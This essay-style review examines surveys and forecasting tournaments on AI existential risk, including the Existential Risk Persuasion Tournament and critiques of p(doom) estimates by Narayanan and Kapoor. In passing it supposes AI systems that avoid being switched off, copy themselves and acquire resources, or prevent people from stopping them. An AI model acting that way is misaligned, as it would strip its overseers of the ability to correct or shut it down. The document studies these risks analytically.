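The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey that asked over 4,000 researchers an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" By Portfolio's account, only 3% named existential risk. A researcher can, without contradiction, believe in a 10% chance of catastrophe and worry more about something that is already happening. In the fourth AI Impacts survey, 83% thought AI's help in spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, while 46% said the same of a powerful AI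 with badly set goals.

### Who answers

When only 10% or 15% of the people invited respond to a survey, self-selection may skew the results. One reader of Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) objected that many AI researchers don't seem very concerned about the risks and may never have opened the survey.

Grace has an interest in defending her own survey, but her evidence is fairly strong. About 95% of the people who started the 2023 survey finished it, so few quit in protest at the questions about extinction. Only about 10% said they had been particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, which limits how many could be AI safety specialists. The researchers who had thought about those effects "a little" or "very little" had the same median estimate, 5%, as everyone else.

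None of this rules out a moderate bias. Suppose that researchers who would put the risk at 10% or more were twice as likely to reply to the fourth survey as those who would not. The 51% among respondents would then correspond to about 34% of everyone invited, which would still support Grace's own modest conclusion. In a remark reprinted in the Washington Examiner's *AI ‘superintelligence’ would pose 5% or greater risk of extinction, researchers claim*, she said that the general belief in a "non-minuscule risk" is much more informative than the exact percentage.

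The choice of whom to invite can also affect a survey's results. AI Impacts draws its sample from people who publish, and the leading AI companies publish less than they used to, so their researchers, who may hold different views, are probably underrepresented. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, but academics were more sceptical than company researchers that it would lead to explosive growth.

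People who choose to attend a talk on AI risk can give much higher estimates of that risk than AI researchers do. In March 2026, about 180 people at Harvard heard Nate Soares present the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and answer questions from Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) analyses the answers of the 89 who completed a survey both before and after. Their median estimate of existential risk was in the 40–60% band before the talk, around ten times the median among AI researchers in 2023, and in the 60–80% band afterwards.

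Kestin and Soares had also changed the question. They told people to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded", so the answers are conditional estimates. They offered seven bands, and people with no idea may well have chosen the middle one, 40–60%. But the audience was also unusual in its answers to a question that had not been changed. Before the talk, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. The 70% that the audience ended with is strong evidence about who goes to such a talk, some evidence of how persuasive Soares is, and almost no evidence of how likely extinction is.

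Surveying more respondents adds little information if they all got their answers from the same source. In November 2026, Kauk put the general question from 2023, word for word, to 241 language models from 33 developers. The models' median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the researchers. The models mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters in 18% of their explanations. Kauk concludes that the models probably echo their training data, which includes the published polls, and that their agreement could give users the impression of a consensus that does not exist among people.

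The 241 models are not much more independent of each other than 200 newspapers that print the same agency report. Human respondents may have the same problem to a lesser degree, since anyone who took the survey in December 2024 could have seen the headlines about the 5% figure earlier that year.

### Why researchers disagree

One explanation for the wide spread is that many researchers know little about the arguments. Severin Field's survey of AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), found that many were highly skilled in machine learning but had had limited exposure to the core concepts of AI safety. For example, researchers who have never encountered the argument that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to avoid being switched off are unlikely to have an answer to it.

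But unfamiliarity with the arguments doesn't seem to explain much of the spread, because in the 2023 survey people who knew them gave similar answers to people who didn't. The same was true at Harvard before the talk. Afterwards, 60% of those who had previously heard little about the subject raised their estimates, while none of the ten self-described experts did and two lowered theirs. One sympathetic talk can evidently change newcomers' estimates, but ten experts are too few to show how knowing the arguments for longer affects estimates.

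In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used several language models to break down interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast into conclusions and their premises. Each premise was a definition, a present fact, a forecast, a claim about cause and effect, or a value judgement. The interviews contained 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 87 were optimistic and 106 pessimistic. They compared optimistic and pessimistic conclusions in pairs and looked for the premises on which each pair differed.

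Researchers found that the two sides in debates about AI rarely disagreed about present facts and differed mainly over forecasts and causes. For example, the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both consider extinction unacceptable and agree about what AI can do now, but disagree about how fast it will improve and whether humanity could recover from its failures. Carlsmith and Soares similarly disagree about whether warnings would come before a takeover. In the debate about AI companions, people also disagreed about what counts as genuine human connection, which no experiment can settle.

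One weakness of the method is that podcast guests are not a sample of researchers. Another is that, for about three quarters of the conclusions, the language models had to supply at least one premise that the speaker never stated, although two human coders checked the results for thirty speakers. Still, if the finding is right, evidence could in principle narrow the disagreement about extinction, though it would be difficult to get that evidence before anyone builds the systems in question.

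### What researchers want done

Researchers' estimates of the risk do not directly show which policies they favour. In the fourth survey, researchers said what global pace of AI development over the next five years would make them most optimistic. Faster and slower development each got 34%, and 29% chose the current pace. Support for a "much slower" pace had grown from 5% to 9%.

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping development of the most capable AI systems. This is probably the survey that the news site Cybernews ran online from 1 to 9 October. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report on the Cybernews survey, puts the sample at 103 people who had published or contributed to AI papers,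 and reports that nearly 40% wanted to slow development of the most advanced systems. If both articles describe the same survey, more than a tenth of respondents must have wanted to stop that development altogether.

Opinion may well have shifted since December 2024, because Cybernews ran its survey after weeks of almost daily warnings from people in the industry. But even a perfectly random sample of 103 has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so "more than half" could easily be less than half of the field. The surveys also covered different questions. Someone could want the few most powerful systems held back and still hope that AI as a whole develops faster. In a 2025 survey covered by Tech Brew (2025), four in ten researchers said that AI shouldn't be developed as quickly as possible, but they could still be happy with the present speed.

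The Cybernews respondents also had mixed views. About 64% found it very or somewhat plausible that a self-improving AI would be a major risk to humanity within five years, though "plausible" could mean a 2% chance to one person and 50% to another. Nearly half expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be good, and 29% expected it to be bad. These answers are compatible, because a person who expects a good outcome may still want to slow AI development to make that outcome more likely.

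Researchers agree much more about safety research. In the fourth AI Impacts survey, 72% wanted more or much more of it, over twice the share that wanted slower progress. A researcher can support more safety research just as readily whether they put the risk at 2% or 50%, and whether or not they want AI to develop faster.

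## Forecasting tournaments and the gap between experts and superforecasters

Forecasting tournaments reward accuracy and let participants argue about their forecasts. AI Impacts, by contrast, paid researchers for their time rather than their accuracy, and none of them had to defend a number to someone who disagreed. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, co-founded by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament on the gravest dangers facing humanity. Its 169 participants were 80 superforecasters, who had a measured record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts, and 89 experts, including AI researchers and people who study existential risk at think tanks.

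According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the tournament was meant to combine the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill at prediction so that both groups would agree on good estimates. After four months the groups still disagreed widely, most of all on AI.

### How to reward a forecast of extinction

A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. For example, if you believe a currency has a 10% chance of collapsing next year and say 10%, your expected score is 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1², or 0.09. If you say 0% or 20% instead, it is 0.10.

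This incentive disappears when the question is whether humanity will be extinct by 2100. Most participants won't live to see the answer, and if it is yes, nobody will be there to collect a prize. Someone who cared only about the prize could safely say 0%. Shortly before the tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) acknowledged in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary tournaments suit the subject badly, because feedback is slow and it is hard to find early events that can stand in for the long-run outcome.

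The Institute instead used reciprocal scoring, in which participants predict what other participants will forecast. The Institute paid bonuses to people who did this well and also wrote persuasive explanations. Organisers can score these predictions as soon as everyone has answered. Participants who expect the others to weigh the evidence carefully can best predict their answers by doing the same. But the method also rewards people for sharing the group's mistakes. If everyone expects the others to say 5%, a prediction of 5% scores well regardless of the actual risk.

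The tournament ran from June to October 2022 in four stages. Participants first made individual forecasts, then revised them in teams, where they read each other's reasons and tried to persuade each other. The 172 questions ranged from events in the next two years to the fate of humanity by 2100.

### What four months of argument changed

The table shows the median forecasts for 2100. The figures for AI come from *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, and those for all causes together come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. A catastrophe here is an event that kills at least 10% of people.

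| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |

The experts thought extinction by AI was about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did. Most of this gap seems to come from disagreement about whether AI will cause a catastrophe at all. Dividing each group's median for extinction by its median for catastrophe gives a rough estimate of the chance that an AI catastrophe would kill everyone, which is about one in four for the experts and a little under one in five for the superforecasters. This suggests that disagreement over RAND's question, whether anything could kill every human, accounts for a small part of the gap.

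The superforecasters took the danger from AI seriously. They considered nuclear weapons almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, but AI about five times as likely to cause extinction. When the Institute asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks, both groups gave AI the largest share. Even a 0.38% chance of extinction implies an expected toll of about 30 million deaths, compared with 240 million at 3%.

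Neither side materially changed the other's views, despite the bonuses for persuasion. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find this puzzling if participants were weighing the evidence impartially. They suspect that people looked for evidence that confirmed their existing views, and did so more freely on questions where no result could embarrass them. In support of this, the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts only about the distant future, and they overestimated how worried the other participants were.

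This evidence also fits the explanation that neither experts nor superforecasters are biased, and that they may simply have different theories of how AI risk develops over the long term. Similarly, two doctors can agree that a patient will be well next month but disagree about the next thirty years because they have different theories of a slow disease.

The format may also have made persuasion harder. In the discussion of the announcement, one participant described a team of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, where feedback often took so long, more than a week, that the participant had forgotten the details of the question. Another commenter noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so the experts who stayed may have been unusually interested in the subject.

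The experts also had closer ties to the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common. About 42% of them had attended one of its meetings, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The gap between the groups therefore partly reflects their different social circles, and other experts might have given lower estimates.

The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of every risk. This would support the superforecasters' lower estimates if people who are good at predicting opinions are also good at predicting catastrophes. The Institute treats that link as a hypothesis to test over the coming decades.

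### Sceptics and concerned forecasters try again

One explanation for the failure was that the two sides had never properly engaged with each other. In April and May 2023 the Institute tested this with an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree and what evidence would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had all put extinction by AI below 1% in the tournament. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew AI well. Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, recommended many of them.

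Over eight weeks, the typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical concerned participant spent 31. They debated on an online forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other side. On these calls, both had to summarise the other's view.

The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, the population stayed below one million or yearly output stayed below $1 trillion. This definition is much narrower than Carlsmith's. It excludes a scenario in which AI systems take permanent control of a large and prosperous human population.

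| Question | Sceptics' median | Concerned median |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills more than 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI outperforms humans in over 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI causes extinction, halves the population or makes life very bad within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
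| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

At the end, the highest estimate among the sceptics was 2% and the lowest among the concerned participants was 2.4%, so the two groups didn't overlap. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates. Three of them said this was because governments and the public had begun to respond to AI after the release of GPT-4, a reason unrelated to the sceptics' arguments.

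Misunderstanding does not explain the remaining gap well. In a survey afterwards, each side could describe the other's best arguments much as the other side did. For example, both knew that sceptics rely on how many things would have to go wrong, and that concerned participants rely on how hard alignment is.

The two groups also agree that AI will probably surpass people at nearly all cognitive work this century, but they disagree about how long after that AI would determine what happens in the world. The sceptics expect it to take more than three centuries. Some of them said that AI would also need physical abilities, and that a long tail of tasks would still require humans. This explains some delay, but hardly centuries, since AI that could do nearly all cognitive work could also help develop robots. The Forecasting Research Institute lists this gap among its unanswered questions.

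The thousand-year estimates are close, but this can be misleading because they include outcomes milder than existential catastrophe, such as a world in which people rate their well-being below 4 out of 10, and the sceptics spread their 30% over the whole period. If it were spread evenly, only about 2.3 percentage points would fall before 2100. The sceptics thus expect roughly as much trouble from AI as the concerned group does, but much later, when people will have had more time to prepare.

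The two groups base their forecasts on different reference classes. The sceptics start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants start from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived on their continents. The concerned participants also put more trust in arguments with many theoretical steps. Neither difference is specific to AI, which may be why eight weeks of discussing AI did so little to reduce the disagreement.

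One sceptic wrote that policy should be the same whether the chance of 60% of humanity dying is 1% or 25%, because both are "too damn high". This argument is reasonable for safety research, but less so for a worldwide halt, where the size of the risk matters more.

### The answers that would change their minds

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes, meaning questions that will be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change someone's risk estimate for 2100. The participants forecast the most promising ones, giving the probability of each event and their risk estimate if it happened. The organisers then worked out each person's estimate if it didn't happen.

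Some of the most informative questions for each group were these:

| Event by 2030 | Group | Probability of the event | Risk by 2100 if it happens | Risk by 2100 if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respected alignment researchers change their minds about AI risk | Concerned | 20% | 6% | 32% |
| Major powers go to war | Concerned | 11.5% | 40% | 19% |
| Superforecasters as a group change their minds about AI risk | Sceptics | 5% | 1% | 0.02% |
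| Progress towards technologies that could cause extinction | Sceptics | 20% | 0.75% | 0.19% |

Each group would be strongly influenced if the people it already trusts changed their minds. That can be sensible, because those people would presumably have a reason, but it gives nobody outside the group any evidence about AI.

Both sides forecast whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 an AI system that could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The concerned group gave this a 25% chance and the sceptics 1%. Such a finding would matter to both sides. The sceptics' median risk estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1%, but the concerned group's would be 25%, so the two sides would still be 24 points apart.

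This was the best question Rosenberg and colleagues found for bringing the two sides together. They calculated that it would, on average, reduce the gap between a typical pair of opponents by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

The report gives a hypothetical example of a much better question. Alice puts the risk of extinction from AI at 1% and Bob puts it at 40%. They agree that extinction is 90% likely if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030, and very unlikely otherwise, but Alice gives such growth a 1% chance and Bob gives it 44%. In 2030 they will learn whether the growth happened, and almost all their disagreement will vanish. The real participants disagreed about what the events would mean for the risk as well as whether they would happen, so the answer to any single question could not resolve much of their disagreement.

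The sceptics' low estimates also limit how much they can expect to change their minds. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% cannot consistently think there is more than a 10% chance that she will later put it above 1%. If she did, her estimate today would have to be higher than 0.1%. She could still respond to strong evidence of a higher risk, but she must think such evidence is unlikely to appear.

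Several popular topics were almost useless as cruxes. The median participant on either side would not change their estimate if AI sped up American economic growth by 2030 or if governments required testing before companies released new models.

### Who was right about the near future

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had been resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares the forecasts with these outcomes. Both experts and superforecasters underestimated AI progress, but superforecasters underestimated it more.

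| What AI systems achieved | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
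| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

The superforecasters had expected the first Olympiad gold medal in 2035 and the experts in 2030.

Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. Experts expected faster technical progress in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate than the superforecasters' on AI and less accurate on climate. Both groups expected too much progress in climate technology. For example, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when superforecasters had predicted $4.50 and experts $3.50.

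Individual experts and superforecasters easily beat a sample of the educated public. They did not beat two simple rules, one predicting that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. Many of the questions were about slow trends or unlikely events that did not happen, and such rules do well on both. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, which supports reporting medians. But the median works by cancelling individual errors, so it cannot remove an error that most participants share, as they did about AI.

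The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on these questions with their estimates of long-run risk for 2100, and the correlations were all close to zero. Someone who wants to trust the better forecasters therefore can't tell from this record how worried to be about the long-run risks.

Four AI results that superforecasters thought improbable had all arrived by 2025, so sceptics who argue that the world usually changes slowly should rely less on that rule when they forecast AI. This need not raise their estimate of the risk much, since they already expected AI to surpass humans at most cognitive work by 2100 and did not think that this alone would lead to extinction.

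Skilled forecasters also disagree among themselves. The Irish Times cites a group of nine who in 2023 put the chance of an AI catastrophe killing most of humanity by 2200 at 30.5%. Their longer horizon explains some of the difference from the tournament's 2.13%, but they were predicting a much worse event. A comment on *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* compares the tournament's forecasts with those of Samotsvety, another forecasting group. The commenter guesses that Samotsvety's members had spent longer on the subject and knew more about AI, but warns that the questions may have differed too much for a direct comparison.

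### Why a good record says little about a 1% event

The Brier score heavily penalises a forecaster who gives a low probability to an event that then happens, as it did in the Olympiad forecasts. A forecaster who gave the superforecasters' 2.3% would score 0.977², or about 0.95, close to the worst possible score of 1. One who gave the experts' 8.6% would score 0.914², or about 0.84, which is still poor but clearly better.

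Such differences nearly disappear when an improbable event does not happen. Suppose an event has a true probability of 1%. Fatima forecasts 1% and Erik forecasts 0.1%, which is too low by a factor of ten. If the event does not happen, Fatima scores 0.01², or 0.0001, and Erik scores 0.001², or 0.000001, so his score is better by a tiny margin. If the event happens, Fatima scores 0.980 and Erik scores 0.998, so her score is better by about 0.018.

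An ordinary question can easily outweigh this advantage. Suppose they also forecast tomorrow's weather, Erik says there is a 70% chance of rain, Fatima says 60%, and it rains. Erik scores 0.09 and Fatima 0.16, a difference of 0.07 in Erik's favour. That is about four times as much as Fatima gained from being right about the rare event, even in the case where it happened.

It takes many questions about rare events to show which forecaster is better. If Fatima and Erik each answered 38 independent questions, the number resolved in the tournament, there would be a 68% chance (0.99^38) that none of the events happened, in which case Erik would have the better record on every question. They would need about 2,000 such questions before Fatima's expected lead was twice the usual random variation. Nobody has a record that long on global catastrophes, and the superforecasters earned their reputation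 mostly on political and economic questions that were resolved within two years.

### Forecasting smaller harms

Forecasts of events that kill fifty or a thousand people are easier to learn from, because people will survive to check them. The Forecasting Research Institute now asks about such events in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the May and June 2026 round, in which participants estimated the chance that by the end of 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The median was 62% for experts, 70% for superforecasters and 35% for the public.

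Here the superforecasters were more worried than the experts, so their low estimates of extinction do not come from a general belief that AI is safe. If such an event happens, both groups give a 25% chance that it will come by 2031 and a 50% chance that it will come by 2035. Multiplying the experts' medians gives about a 16% chance of one by 2031, which is high enough for the outcome to be useful evidence of the panel's accuracy within a few years.

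The panel also considered an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people within five years. Its estimates are conditional on how far AI progresses by 2030. In the slow scenario AI is still only a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks.

| AI catastrophe by | Median expert, slow progress | Median expert, rapid progress |
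|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Even assuming rapid progress, the panel's experts put the risk by 2100 slightly below the 12% that the AI experts gave in 2022 without that assumption. The two groups contain different people, and the earlier one had close ties to effective altruism, so the lower figure is only weak evidence that experts have become less worried. But it suggests that the size of the gap between experts and superforecasters depends heavily on which experts are asked.

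The experts and superforecasters gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Forecasting Research Institute did not count this because the models had already been released. Fixing a question's terms in advance prevents forecasters from reinterpreting the result in their favour, but it can also exclude important events.

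Tetlock is involved in another project, the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which AI systems make the forecasts. Harford explains in a September 2026 Financial Times column that the systems estimate the chance of AI causing losses of various sizes, from a billion pounds or a thousand lives up to the deaths of 10% of the world's population. People can check the forecasts of smaller losses and may learn from them about the larger ones. The systems put the chance of AI killing around a billion people at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. They put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause at 8.5% by 2050.

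Machine forecasters can answer far more questions than a panel of experts and can update their answers every day. But, like the language models Kauk surveyed, they may partly repeat published human forecasts. If so, their agreement with the panel would add little evidence.

It is also hard to estimate the chance of 800 million deaths from the chance of a thousand. If AI had a 60% chance of killing a thousand people in one event by 2050, and each tenfold increase in the death toll made an event half as likely, the chance of 800 million deaths would be about 1%. If each tenfold increase made an event a third as likely, the chance would be about 0.09%. Experience with accidents that kill a thousand or ten thousand people could help show which ratio is closer for smaller death tolls. But the ratio might change for larger ones, for example if an AI system that could kill a hundred million people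 could also prevent anyone from stopping it.

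## The argument that the risk is too speculative for a number

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think governments should give no weight to estimates of the probability that AI will wipe out humanity, however forecasters arrive at them. They argued this in a 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, in the newsletter they now call AI as Normal Technology. They object to using these estimates to justify laws, especially laws that restrict AI development. They don't object to forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel.

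They write that a forecaster can convince a sceptic only by pointing to past frequencies, reasoning from a theory, or offering a personal judgement backed by a good track record. In their view, none of these works for extinction by AI.

### Frequencies, theories and judgements

An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. Choosing a different reference class might change the estimate by 20%, which is good enough for setting a premium. Political events are harder to estimate this way, because a forecaster in 2015 could have compared a Greek exit from the euro with failed negotiations, withdrawals from treaties or forced currency conversions. Narayanan and Kapoor find nothing similar enough to extinction by AI to use as a reference class. Others have tried animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people, but none of these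 cases shows whether anyone can build superintelligence or keep control of it.

Counting the deaths that AI has already caused wouldn't help either. The blogger titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that there are too few to establish a trend. Any trend would also describe present systems, but people are worried about future ones.

A good theory can make up for missing cases, as it does with asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can model how the frequency falls as the size rises, so they can estimate how often very large asteroids strike. Data from nuclear tests help them work out how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin the world's harvests. Nobody knows of a similar law connecting small AI accidents with large ones. Some researchers have tried to predict when human-level AI will arrive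 by estimating how much computation the human brain performs. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the assumptions behind these predictions shaky, and even a correct date would not show whether people would lose control of the AI.

That leaves personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the 2022 tournament, an AI expert at the upper quartile put the chance of extinction at 12%, at least a hundred times the estimate from a superforecaster at the lower quartile. Narayanan and Kapoor were unimpressed by the participants' written reasons, which included the ideas that an AI might accidentally kill everyone by cooling the planet to make computers run faster, or that it might look for resources in space and leave the Earth alone.

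This criticism is fair for the last steps of the argument, where nobody has relevant experience. It is weaker for the earlier steps, such as estimating how soon AI will be able to do a certain kind of work. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people can forecast such milestones and learn from the results, as long as the question is precise and the milestone matters. So part of an extinction estimate could rest on tested forecasting skill.

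### Whether anyone can measure skill at rare events

Narayanan and Kapoor describe two forecasters who know the true probability of every event they forecast. The first always reports it. The second does too, except that she never goes below 1%, so she gives a one-in-a-million event a probability of 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor ask how many forecasts it would take to be 95% sure that the first forecaster had the better score.

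Under the Brier score, it would take about a trillion forecasts to detect a forecaster who never gives a probability below 1%. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, only one event in a hundred falls below her floor, and the error worsens her score very little on each of those. If the floor is ε, her average loss is of the order of ε³, or one in a million for a 1% floor, which is easily lost in chance variation. The number of forecasts needed grows as 1/ε⁶. Under the logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, it grows as 1/ε⁴, and a hundred million forecasts would be enough. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that nobody can detect a forecaster who systematically overestimates rare risks.

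These enormous numbers come from assuming that the two forecasters answer different questions. If both answered the same ones, their scores would differ only on the rare events, and about 80,000 questions would be enough under the Brier score. Only about 800 of those would need to concern events with a probability below 1%. A simpler test needs even fewer questions. If a forecaster gives each of 300 independent events a 1% chance and none of them happens, her estimates are probably too high, because the chance of seeing none at a true rate of 1% is 0.99^300, or about 5%.

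Overestimation is therefore detectable in principle. But nobody has 300 resolved questions about events that resemble extinction by AI, and skill at other questions may not carry over. For example, a forecaster's excellent record on elections would not be a good reason to believe her prediction that aliens will land within a year.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published estimates are too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about existential risk are more likely to take up forecasting. Logarithmic scoring may push estimates up further. It gives an infinite penalty for a forecast of 0% if the event then happens, so a forecaster who is unsure has a reason to choose the top of her range.

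They decline to discuss reasons why the estimates might be too low, because they think the burden of proof falls on people who want to restrict freedom. Even if that is a good rule for politics, it isn't evidence about which way the estimates are wrong. They also say that anyone who uses the estimates should prefer the superforecasters' lower ones, because trained forecasters have outperformed subject experts in other fields. This is hard to reconcile with their claim that forecasting skill in other fields is no evidence of skill at forecasting extinction.

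### What a government owes the people it restricts

A government that forbids something owes people an explanation, unlike someone who offers odds on a horse race. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a liberal state should not limit freedom because of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject". Their example is a law against releasing open models, which anyone can download and run. Companies and researchers who benefit from such models would ask why they should give them up, and they could not check an answer that was only someone's estimate of a 10% risk.

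The numbers can also lose their meaning when they reach policymakers. Narayanan and Kapoor think experts express vague fears as precise-looking numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears. For example, Lina Khan, as chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would reserve that label for people whose estimate was about a thousand times lower.

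The principle about freedom rules out an unexplained number as the only reason for a law. A government could still justify the law by saying that companies cannot reliably control the systems they are building, and by publishing test results that anyone can examine.

The principle also applies to the people who would bear the risk. The belief that superintelligence will be safe is also controversial, and reasonable people can reject it. Many of those at risk never agreed to let anyone build it. Leaving companies free to do so protects the companies' freedom but may make everyone else less safe.

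Another objection, from a reader of the essay, is that a p(doom) does not show what a policy would change. Analysts can estimate the danger from an asteroid by assuming that people do nothing, but AI poses no danger unless somebody builds it. Companies also make their systems more controllable because customers want products that do as they are told, so it is hard to say what AI development without safety work would look like. The reader concluded that probabilities are useless here. That goes too far, because a forecaster can estimate the risk both if a particular law passes and if it fails. A legislator needs to know the difference between those two estimates, though it may be even harder to estimate than the risk itself.

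### What makes a risk speculative

*AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor's longer 2025 essay, defines a speculative risk as one whose true probability may be zero for all we know, and adds that further research could settle the question. Early in 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. More measurements resolved the matter because the asteroid was already either on course to hit or not. A 10% chance of nuclear war in the next decade is different because it mostly reflects events that haven't happened yet, so more observation now would not remove much of the uncertainty. Narayanan and Kapoor put catastrophic misalignment in the same class as the asteroid because that risk depends on assumptions about AI systems that may turn out to be false.

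The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects AI to improve itself rapidly within the next decade, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The paper calls the distinction incoherent, because someone with perfect foreknowledge would put the probability of each event, nuclear war or an AI catastrophe, at either 0% or 100%. People without that foreknowledge disagree about both. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16% to 40%, and two groups of skilled forecasters once differed by a factor of ten over the yearly risk of dying in one.

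The distinction still makes sense if it concerns mechanisms. Nuclear weapons work, and the doubt is about whether anyone will use them. With misalignment, people also doubt whether the mechanism exists. In the terms used earlier for the atomic bomb, nuclear war is realisable, while an AI takeover may be only conceivable.

But this does not make the second risk smaller. If there is a 50% chance that the mechanism is real, and a 20% chance of catastrophe if it is, the overall probability is 10%, as in the nuclear war example. A mole that may be cancerous is also a speculative risk, because it is either malignant or harmless and a biopsy can show which. Given that doubt, a sensible patient has the biopsy rather than ignoring the mole.

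The AI Futures Project writers also argue that setting speculative risks aside amounts to betting that they are small. They compare this with a dispute over Covid-19 that the economist Tyler Cowen described on 3 March 2020. One camp saw cases growing exponentially in Wuhan and expected a pandemic. The other thought the world seldom changes so quickly and that the worst forecasts relied on too many unproven assumptions. The writers think the second camp was wrong to act as if people were safe because the danger was uncertain.

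Covid is a favourable example for them because, by March 2020, people had case counts and a long history of earlier pandemics, whereas nobody has data on superintelligence. They also mention the 1910 panic over Halley's Comet, when the feared disaster did not happen. One correct warning and one false alarm don't show how often speculative fears come true.

The writers also admit that they are inferring the advice they attack, since Narayanan and Kapoor never explicitly tell governments to ignore speculative risks. In the 2024 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that governments should do something about existential risk but should not restrict AI development. The bet is therefore about restrictions, and the case for rejecting them because the danger is unproven does depend on the danger being small or the restrictions being useless.

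### Whether research could settle the question

Uncertainty about a risk is a good reason to do research if research can resolve it, but Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, suggest that the research may be unusually difficult in this case. They examine the hypothesis that "virtually any goal specification, pursued to the extreme", would lead to human extinction. They name it after Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. They take no position on whether the hypothesis is true, and ask what a mathematical model would need to include to test the usual argument for it.

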